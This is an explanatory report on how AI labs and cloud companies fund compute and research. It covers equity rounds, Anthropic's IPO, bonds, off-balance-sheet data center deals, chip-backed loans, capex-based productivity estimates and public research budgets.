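Labs have to raise most of the money for researchers' pay, and for any rent that revenue from customers does not cover, by selling shares. Investors who buy shares in a private lab own part of it but have no promise of repayment. If the lab fails, shareholders receive nothing until it has repaid its lenders.

Venture funds accept this risk by buying stakes in many start-ups and counting on a few to succeed, but frontier labs now need more money than most of these funds can supply. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of investment. Amazon put in $50 billion, and the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank put in $30 billion each. Together they received about 13% of OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion before the investment. Companies like Amazon and Nvidia are called strategic investors because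 they also want the lab as a customer.

OpenAI's next round went less smoothly. After postponing its stock market listing, the company sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). In early November it raised a first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). SoftBank took part again, along with MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi. The round could eventually reach $20 billion, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026). By November 12 it had reached $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

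The lower valuation alone would have made little difference to OpenAI. To raise $30 billion, it would have to sell 2.4% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, compared with 2.1% at $1.4 trillion. The shortfall in funding matters more for research, since by mid-November investors had put in only half of what OpenAI had wanted.

### Public share offerings

A stock market listing lets a lab raise money from people and funds that cannot buy private shares. Anthropic sold 1.1 billion new shares in November at $83 each and received $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The sale was larger than SpaceX's, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026).

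Anthropic's IPO price was above the range the company had proposed and valued it at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Investors had earlier expected a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to Reuters, so the price is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it seems. Still, Anthropic completed the sale in a week when companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Investors were still buying AI shares, though they had become less willing to pay high prices for them.

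If the share price later falls, shareholders bear the loss and Anthropic keeps the money it raised, though its next share sale would raise less and the stock it gives employees would be worth less. The chance of a listing also helps a lab long before the listing happens. Hall and Lerner found that venture capital works less well in countries without a developed stock market, where funds have trouble selling their stakes.

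Anthropic raised another $26.0 billion in a private sale at the same price. The two sales, plus the $131 billion that Mowshowitz estimates it already had, give it roughly $249 billion. That covers little more than a quarter of its $895.4 billion in compute commitments, and the rest will have to come from revenue and future investors.

### Suppliers who fund their customers

The buyers in Anthropic's private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or memory, or rent out computing power. They provided 22% of the new money that Anthropic raised that week.

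The cost of such a deal to a supplier depends on demand from its other customers. Say a chip maker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The stake has cost the chip maker $3 billion if nobody else wanted the chips, but the full $10 billion if another customer would have paid that much in cash for them. Funding a customer is therefore cheapest when demand is weak. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales either way, so investors who look only at sales may overestimate demand.

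Investors may also attach conditions that direct their money away from research. When OpenAI announced the investments from Amazon and Nvidia, it also announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia computing for inference.

When a supplier owns a stake in an AI lab, its shareholders lose both the investment and a large customer if the lab fails. A supplier can take on similar risk without paying anything upfront. Google did this when it agreed to cover part of the loss at the Lake Mariner data center if the tenant, Fluidstack, stopped paying rent.

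### Corporate bonds

Hyperscalers can borrow against everything they own and earn. An Alphabet bondholder has a claim on the company's advertising revenue as well as its data centers, and would normally lose money only after shareholders had lost almost everything. Pension funds, insurers and bond funds buy much of this debt.

Most of the bonds hyperscalers sold in 2025 mature in more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The Bank of England expects their bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds sold by investment-grade companies. The cost of insuring hyperscalers' bonds against default has risen, especially for those with lower ratings. BIS attributes this to the number of bonds on sale and to doubts about what the projects will earn.

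A hyperscaler can usually spend the money it raises from bonds as it likes. Alphabet, for example, can use it for a data center or for salaries at Google DeepMind, so its bondholders can finance research that few lenders would support on its own.

### Private credit, leases and special-purpose vehicles

A hyperscaler that doesn't want more debt in its accounts can set up a special-purpose vehicle to borrow instead. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" and describes a common arrangement in which several investors put up equity and the vehicle borrows the rest from private credit funds and other institutions. The vehicle builds or buys a data center and repays the loans out of rent. The hyperscaler usually keeps a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the debt.

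Meta's Hyperion, a data center project of about two gigawatts and $30 billion, is a large example. Meta originally owned all of it, then sold 80% of the equity to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion. Blue Owl's stake cost so little because debt covers about 90% of the project's cost, leaving only about $3 billion of equity.

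The lenders wanted two decades of reliable rent, but Meta did not want to commit for that long when the technology was changing so fast. They compromised on five four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049, when the debt matures. Meta can give up some or all of the campus at each renewal. The venture would then sell that part, and Meta would pay the difference if the price fell below an agreed minimum. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the best offer $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

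This guarantee protects the bondholders as long as Meta can pay. Blue Owl's investors have less protection, because their equity absorbs any loss the guarantee does not cover before the bondholders lose anything. Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference costs Meta about $270 million in the first year and over $5 billion by 2049, which it pays through higher rent. In return, Meta keeps both the future leases and the guarantee off its accounts, although it is certain to owe money under one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that shareholders value Meta like a fast-growing software company, and that keeping this valuation is worth far more than the extra interest. This argument holds only if investors give less weight to a commitment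 that is missing from the accounts, even though it is public. Some of the extra interest may instead pay for Meta's right to leave early.

The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. If a tenant that has given no guarantee leaves, the landlord and its lenders bear the loss. Hyperscalers also own many data centers, so when they need less computing they can move work into their own buildings and let leases end. Landlords might therefore lose much of their business after a small fall in demand.

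### Loans against chips

Lenders can also finance the equipment inside a data center, as they did for the vehicle that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders have a claim on the chips and the lease payments. Airlines have long leased planes in a similar way, but a plane can fly for decades, while a chip may lose most of its value when a better one comes out.

A lender can allow for the falling value of chips by requiring quick repayment. If a fund lends $700 million against $1 billion of chips and the borrower repays $175 million a year, the debt is $525 million after one year. If the chips have lost 40% of their value by then, they are worth $600 million, which is enough to repay the loan. If a much better chip has come out and the old ones have lost 60%, they are worth $400 million, and the fund would lose $125 million if the borrower defaulted and no one else had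 guaranteed the debt.

Borrowers are most likely to default when there is too much computing for sale, which is also when used chips are worth the least. Lenders can protect themselves by lending less or asking for faster repayment. Either step makes computing more expensive in the chips' first years, when they are most useful for research.

### Pension funds and life insurers

Private credit funds lend mostly on behalf of insurers and pension funds, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). These investors have promised to make payments decades from now, so debt backed by 20 years of rent suits them. BIS researchers warned that off-balance-sheet deals were increasing insurers' exposure to the hyperscalers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

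Who bears a loss depends on what the institution has promised. When a pension plan guarantees a fixed benefit, the employer usually has to make up a shortfall, and if the plan is public, the money comes from taxpayers. In a 401(k) account, the worker bears the loss. At a life insurer, shareholders lose first, and policyholders lose only if the company fails. An insurer with $100 billion of assets might owe policyholders $92 billion, leaving $8 billion of shareholders' capital. If it had 5% of its assets in data center debt and lost 40% of that, the $2 billion loss would reduce that capital by a quarter.

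Van Nieuwerburgh found that shares of listed data center landlords now rise or fall by about 1% when the stock market moves by 1%, compared with about 0.5% in the past. Many institutions had regarded data centers as steady investments that did not follow the market, but a pension fund that owns both data centers and technology shares may now lose on both at once.

Careless lending could add to the losses. Some lenders sell their data center mortgages to other investors, which gives them less reason to check whether the borrower can repay. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence that this practice is spreading.

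### The shift from cash to debt

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centers mostly with cash from their operations. In the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected planned investment to outgrow that cash and require more debt, with private credit playing a rapidly growing role. They also noted that share prices had risen far more than one would expect from debt prices. If shareholders are right about future profits, lenders should have little to fear. But the two sets of prices are not quite inconsistent, because a small chance of enormous profits benefits shareholders but not lenders.

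Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, and that outside financing would cover more than half of it. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* and Van Nieuwerburgh both give parts of the breakdown. The last row of the table is the total minus the other rows.

| Source of money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash | $1.4 trillion | 48% |
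| Private credit | $800 billion | 28% |
| Corporate bonds | $200 billion | 7% |
| Structured finance, such as bonds backed by rent | $150 billion | 5% |
| Other outside investors | $350 billion | 12% |

Hyperscalers are on course to sell more than $400 billion of bonds in 2025 and 2026, twice what Morgan Stanley expected all corporate bonds to contribute in four years. Companies use some of the money to repay old debt, so the comparison is loose, but public bond markets have clearly provided more than Morgan Stanley expected.

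The need for money could grow much further. American developers have announced projects that would add up to 200 gigawatts of data centers between 2026 and 2032. At the cost per gigawatt of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, these would cost $8.2 trillion, or about 2.8% of GDP a year, compared with an average of about 2.4% for railroad investment between 1865 and 1890. Developers are unlikely to build everything they have announced, so the $8.2 trillion is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

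In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, expressed more concern. It called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. The Bank put hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion, which includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This is what the companies might have to pay, and their creditors would lose only a fraction of it in most crises.

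If a lab could not sell enough shares to pay its rent, its landlord would struggle to repay a private credit fund, whose investors include insurers and pension funds. The lab's suppliers would lose sales and part of their investment in the lab, and banks that had lent to the landlord might be repaid late. Any of these might then refuse to finance the next data center, even one for a lab with no problems of its own.

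Labs could run short of computing power even without a default. The Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027, so construction could fall behind their plans if lenders and shareholders provided only as much as in 2026.

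## How companies decide what to spend on AI

Even when lenders are willing, a company builds a data center only if it expects to earn enough from it. Economists describe this decision with a simple rule, in which the company keeps building until the expected return on one more unit of capital equals the return investors require plus depreciation, the value the capital loses in a year.

Suppose investors require a 15% annual return and chips lose a quarter of their value each year. A $1 billion cluster of chips then has to bring in $400 million in its first year, after electricity and other running costs. If a company's first cluster would bring in $600 million, its second $480 million, its third $400 million and its fourth $340 million, it should build three. Later clusters earn less because the company serves its best-paying customers first.

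### The formula for desired capital

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use this rule to work out how much capital the AI industry wants. They assume that output *Y* depends on capital *K* and productivity *z*:

*Y = z^(1−α) × K^α*

The desired amount of capital is then

*K\* = z × (α × Ω ÷ (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *K\** is the value of the chips, buildings and power equipment that companies want to have next year.
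- *z* is productivity. If it doubles, so does desired capital.
- *α* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%.
- *r* is the required return, and *δ* is the fraction of its value that capital loses each year.
- *Ω* allows for the chance that productivity will jump next year. It equals 1 if there is no such chance.

If *p* is the chance of a jump and *J* is the factor by which productivity would rise, then

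*Ω = 1 − p + p × J^(1−α)*

The formula leaves out taxes, although deductions for new equipment lower its effective cost.

Suppose *α* is 1/3, so the exponent *1/(1−α)* is 1.5, and the required return rises from 10% to 12%. For chips that lose 20% of their value a year, *r + δ* rises from 30% to 32%, and desired capital falls to (0.30 ÷ 0.32)^1.5 of its old level, a drop of about 9%. For a building that loses 5% a year, *r + δ* rises from 15% to 17%, and desired capital falls by about 17%. Demand for short-lived chips, like demand for research that soon becomes obsolete, is therefore less sensitive to interest rates than demand for buildings.

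Expectations about AI can matter more than the required return. If companies see a 50% chance that productivity will soon rise by a factor of 2.7, they want 78% more capital than if they saw no chance of it. If they lowered that estimate to 40%, the capital they want would fall by about 9%, the same drop as for chips when the required return rises by two percentage points. A disappointing AI model could plausibly lower managers' estimates by that much.

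Companies' yearly spending on capital swings more widely than the amount of capital they want. A company with $100 billion of chips that lose 20% of their value a year spends $20 billion a year to maintain that stock. If it decides it needs only $91 billion of chips, it spends $11 billion that year, a cut of 45%. If buildings lose 5% of their value a year, a 17% drop in the value of the buildings a company wants would stop construction for more than three years.

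### What capital spending implies about AI

Wachter and Wachter also infer what companies expect from what they spend. Together, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had $155 billion of capex in 2022, about the same in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026, mostly from the companies themselves, came to $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimated $1,090 billion for 2027.

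They assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value a year and that the 2022 spending only replaced what wore out. The companies would then have started with $620 billion of capital. If productivity rises by a factor *J*, they want *J* times as much. Over four years they have to replace the first year's losses, buy the extra capital and then replace a quarter of the larger stock three times:

*total spending = 620 × (0.25 + (J − 1) + 0.75 × J)*

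Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which gives a *J* of about 2.7. This means the companies are spending as if AI capital and the people who work with it had become 2.7 times as productive.

The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. No company had given formal guidance for 2027, yet that year makes up 44% of the total. Applying the same method to 2024–2026 alone gives a jump of about 2.0. If AI capital loses only 15% of its value a year, the four-year figure falls to 2.2. But the true jump could be larger, because some of the 2022 spending went to Amazon's warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

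To project growth, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly capex afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

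Only the first jump comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% chances because they represent the greatest uncertainty, so capex is not evidence for the two faster scenarios. Even the moderate scenario is well above the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% in ten years. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Acemoglu's excludes output from the extra capital itself.

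In the moderate scenario, capital spending falls by more than half from its 2027 level even though the companies were right about AI, because once they have the capital they want, they only need to replace it. A steep fall in spending would therefore not prove that the boom had been a mistake, although chip makers and builders would lose much of their business either way.

### Whether companies' expectations are sound

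The 2.7 figure means little unless companies spend only what they can reasonably expect to earn back. Hyperscalers have good information, since they see their customers' orders and usage before outsiders do, and they have a lot to lose if they are wrong.

Competition can lead even well-informed companies to spend too much in total. Suppose five companies are competing for a market worth $1 trillion to the winner. If each has a 20% chance of winning, each may be willing to spend up to $200 billion, and together they could spend the full $1 trillion. If each overestimates its chance at 40%, they could spend $2 trillion, even though all five have estimated the market's value correctly.

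Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this problem, so they repeat their calculation for each company. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so no single company accounts for the result. But the result could still reflect a race, because Oracle would build the same data centers whether it expected the market to grow or expected to take customers from Amazon.

A company may also invest to protect the profits it already has. For example, a search company with $100 billion in annual profit that sees a 30% chance of losing half of it to a rival's AI faces an expected loss of $15 billion a year. The company would be willing to spend up to that much a year on AI that removed the threat, even if the AI brought in no new customers. Such spending can make sense for the company and still add little to the economy.

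In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, the economist Storm takes a harsher view, blaming herd behavior and an irrational fear of missing out. In 2025 investors put $2 billion into each of two start-ups without a product, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Storm also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "I don't care if we burn $50 billion a year." The start-ups are weak evidence of irrationality, since an investor can sensibly buy a stake that will probably fail if success would pay enough. They are also weak evidence about hyperscalers, which had large profits and customers when they began to build.

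Some labs have aims other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. Such a company might spend more on research than would maximize its profits, or forgo a profitable project it considered unsafe. Either choice would weaken the link between spending and expected returns.

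Managers can also be wrong, as telecom companies were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter point out that companies may instead build too little, either because their managers are cautious or because a company with few competitors limits capacity to keep its prices high. Capex is therefore fairly good evidence that each company expects strong demand for its own computing, but much weaker evidence of how far AI will raise productivity.

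### Operating cash and customer orders

The formula doesn't account for limits on how much money a company has. Companies can fund projects most easily from free cash flow, which is the cash from their operations minus capex. When that cash runs out, they have to draw on reserves, sell shares, borrow or lease.

Free cash flow at the largest hyperscalers has fallen quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow over the previous 12 months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before. The 12-month figure was still $151 billion in June, and another quarter with a similar drop would make it negative.

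In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, though part of the shortfall came from a European fine and from stocking up on AI chips to sell to other companies. The four companies' capex rose by about $96 billion over the year, enough to account for the whole decline in their free cash flow.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." He is probably right, since hyperscalers can still borrow easily. But a company with negative free cash flow is less able to ignore a bad month in the bond market than it was when it paid for its data centers out of profits.

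Orders from customers make it less risky for companies to build computing capacity. According to Wachter and Wachter, Microsoft had $627 billion of contracted future revenue from business customers in early 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Oracle had $553 billion and Google's cloud business about $460 billion. Some of Oracle's customers pay for chips in advance or supply their own, so Oracle can expand without raising all the money itself.

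If an AI lab cannot pay for what it has ordered, a cloud company will have built capacity for demand that never comes. Anthropic alone had promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

Hyperscalers have also made long-term purchase commitments. Alphabet's rose from $332 billion in March 2026 to $924 billion in September. Such contracts protect a company from shortages but make it harder to cut spending soon after demand weakens.

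### Spending plans for 2026 and 2027

Companies usually give investors a forecast of their capex, known as guidance. Fitzgerald collected the figures for 2026, which rose between January and October.

| Company | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
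| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The October total is 4–7% higher than the $690 billion that Wachter and Wachter used for the same four companies. Microsoft lowered its July guidance of $175 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, so the cut does not suggest that demand was weakening.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more," and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly." Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, close to Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $985 billion. The research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

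### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

Frontier labs face a similar decision with much less cash from older businesses. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research and $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Kahn. It could have made a large profit for a while by stopping research. But customers can leave with little notice, and many would probably have left once a rival released a better model. Much of a lab's return on research is revenue it would otherwise lose.

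Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to computing bought on short contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year deals. Rijo put the cost of this short-term computing at $5 billion. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations also contributed. Anthropic's willingness to pay a premium suggests that a lack of computing constrained it more than a lack of money in those months.

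Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of its finances. The loss was $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense even though no cash leaves the company.

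Anthropic's compute commitments had grown to $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at its third-quarter rate. A total of $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, which averages about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months.

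In the third quarter, computing and infrastructure took up well over half of Anthropic's revenue. For its computing commitments to take up no more than half, revenue would have to reach $234 billion a year, or 3.4 times its third-quarter rate. Revenue would reach that level within a year if it grew 47% a quarter, but not until late 2029 if it grew 10% a quarter. In the slower case, computing could use up most or all of the company's revenue in the meantime.

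Anthropic has some room to cut back. About $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion in commitments came from contracts that it could end or that depended on conditions not yet met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under contracts without a fixed price. Some of its contracts are "take-or-pay," meaning that it must pay for computing even if it does not use it.

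Customers have promised Anthropic far less. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. The company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which would make its revenue more predictable but lower its margins.

Anthropic had roughly $249 billion after its stock market listing. Even with no revenue, that would cover about two and a half years of commitments, assuming equal payments after the first year and leaving out salaries and other costs. A slowdown in sales would therefore probably not stop its research immediately. It could even free up computing for research at first, because Anthropic could run experiments on idle chips it would have to pay for anyway. If sales stayed weak, the company would eventually have to end leases, lay off researchers or find new investors.

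### The dispute over returns

Assuming their capital loses a quarter of its value each year, the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's study are on course to have about $2.2 trillion of it at the end of 2027, $1.5 trillion more than in 2022. To cover that depreciation and earn a required return of 15%, the additional capital has to bring in about $600 billion a year after running costs.

Storm argued in late 2025 that revenue would never justify spending on this scale. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for a subscription, and businesses could turn to much cheaper Chinese models. DeepSeek's R1 cost $0.14 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $7.50 for OpenAI's o1.

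Storm also expected the cost of serving customers to grow faster than revenue. Between late 2022 and August 2025, the cost of processing a token fell by 98%. But a typical business query used about 220 tokens in 2021 and around 22,000 in 2025, because newer models do much more computation before they answer. By these figures, the cost of a query roughly doubled.

Anthropic's results have since contradicted much of this. Its revenue rose by about 1,300% in the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers rose by 135%. Price competition has been manageable so far. Price cuts and discounts lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. Customers will clearly pay for AI, although one lab's success does not mean the whole industry will earn enough.

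Optimists expect demand to keep growing for years, though two of them, Amazon and Meta, have an interest in reassuring their shareholders. Jassy thinks Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Meta admits that its AI agent, Muse, is expensive to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year and eventually very profitable.

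Payments from labs to cloud companies don't settle the question either. Anthropic has committed to pay $117 billion a year, nearly a fifth of the $600 billion, though some of the money will go to other providers and some will cover running costs. Anthropic can keep paying only if its customers or investors provide the money.

Storm's warning about how quickly chips lose value has held up better. If chips become obsolete in two years, losing half their purchase price each year, a dollar of chips has to bring in 65 cents in its first year to give investors a 15% return. If they last six years, 32 cents is enough. Microsoft and Alphabet both raised the server life assumed in their accounts from four years to six, which increased their reported profits by billions of dollars. Amazon did the same, then cut it to five years for some equipment in 2025 because AI was advancing so quickly.

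Investors' reactions have been mixed. Fitzgerald noted that Amazon's results disappointed Wall Street despite Jassy's forecast. But Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day of trading, while US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows.

Wachter and Wachter write that if the productivity boom does not come, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history." They also note that American railroads kept adding track for decades after their construction boom and abandoned most of it only much later, when cars and highways replaced them. Railroads that built too early could wait for traffic to grow. If chips lose 25% of their value a year, those bought in late 2026 will have lost more than half their value by the end of 2029, so their owners need revenue much sooner.

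## Public budgets, tax rules and state investors

A company weighs the cost of research against what it will itself earn from the work. Much of the benefit can go to others, including rivals who copy the idea, customers who pay less than a product is worth to them, and engineers who take what they learned to their next job. Economists call these benefits spillovers. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

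### Why governments pay for research

Suppose a project would cost a company $100 million and earn it $90 million, while other people would gain $60 million. The company turns it down, even though the project is worth $150 million to society. A grant of slightly more than $10 million would make the project profitable for the company.

Governments can't easily tell which projects need the money. If a government gives $10 million to each of ten projects, and the companies would have carried out eight of them anyway, it spends $100 million to get two extra projects.

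Even with spillovers, some fields may get too much research, because companies racing for the same customers can together overspend. Ideas also cross borders, so a small country that funds research pays the whole cost but keeps only part of the benefit.

### What decides the amount

Governments rarely set budgets by estimating spillovers, and give more weight to security and rivalry. In its memo on research priorities for fiscal year 2027, the White House (2025) named AI among its top priorities, citing American leadership and national security. The memo warned that "American dominance is not guaranteed," according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). China's government published an AI plan in 2017 to build up domestic capacity.

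Rivalry raises AI's share of a research budget more than it raises the total. The president asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion in 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). AI would get $655 million, which is a sixth of the reduced budget but less than NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025.

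A president's budget request is a poor guide to what scientists will receive, because Congress may not go along with it. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF, while Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase. The two chambers have until December 11 to agree on a budget or extend the current one. Widder (2026) argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that NSF's standing in the executive branch has collapsed over 20 years, but that the appropriations committees never stopped defending it.

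Other military needs can also compete with AI for funding. The Pentagon requested $350 billion for 2027 through reconciliation, including $46 billion for AI computing. Reconciliation allows the Senate to pass a budget bill by simple majority. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators doubted in June that such a bill would pass. In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said it was "not going to happen." Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported that he thought a smaller bill might still cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran.

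Deficits also limit budgets. Officials often avoid new borrowing by taking money from another program, so an increase for AI can come out of the funding for other science.

### Grants and government laboratories

The best official count of American public spending on AI research comes from the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) of NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on computing. The figures below include spending on projects mainly about AI and on the AI-related parts of other computing projects.

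| Agency | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (president's request) |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | $1,265 million | $748 million |
| National Science Foundation | $890 million | $517 million |
| Military, including DARPA | $854 million | $636 million |
| Department of Energy | $646 million | $531 million |
| Other agencies | $536 million | $391 million |
| Total | $4,191 million | $2,823 million |

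The president's request was a third below the 2025 estimate, but NITRD notes that agencies usually spend more on computing research than the president proposes. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion in 2026, although the president had asked for about $3.9 billion.

Health research is the largest item in 2025, and much of it applies AI to medicine without trying to improve AI itself. The same is true of the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to use AI in science. In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion for the program across more than 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The projects include searching for treatments for rare childhood cancers and analyzing decades of telescope data.

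Most of the $5 billion is not new money. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Even if agencies spent it all in one year, it would be about 2.5% of the roughly $200 billion the federal government spends on research each year, a figure from The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

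Companies and other partners promised the mission at least another $800 million, though some of this may be services instead of cash. Google, for example, offered $40 million in AI use and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics.

### Europe, China and the comparison with companies

Governments count AI research in different ways. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* describes an attempt at a common method. Researchers searched the project descriptions of 13 public funders in eight countries and the European Union for terms such as "machine learning." They classified a project as AI if its description contained at least one unambiguous term or two ambiguous ones.

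By this count, funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Some funders had no data for the early years, which exaggerates the growth. Funding from those with complete data for 2008 to 2018 rose from $525 million to $2.2 billion. The European Commission was the largest single funder in 2019, after doubling its spending that year.

The European Commission says it now spends about €1 billion a year on AI through its Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programs. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a €200 billion initiative. Companies and private investors had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission hoped to raise the other €50 billion from public sources, but neither part was a research budget.

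China does not publish an AI research budget. Its finance ministry planned 398.1 billion yuan, or about $55 billion, of central government spending on science and technology in 2025, up 10% from the year before. That figure covers every field and excludes spending by local governments, which support many AI companies.

Comparisons between government and companies are fairest when both figures cover only research spending. American businesses performed $37.0 billion of AI research and development in 2022, more than nine times the federal total NITRD counted for 2024. Anthropic alone spent more than twice as much on research and development in the first half of 2026 as the government spent on AI research in 2025. These ratios are rough because the years differ and some public money pays for research inside companies. They probably understate the gap in work on the most capable models, because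 much of the public total goes to applications.

The $344.66 billion of private investment in AI companies in 2025 would not be a fair comparison because it does not measure research spending.

### Procurement

Governments also support AI by buying it. A contract gives a company revenue, which it can spend on research or anything else. Unlike a grant, a contract pays for something a government agency wants to use, so it tends to favor products that already work.

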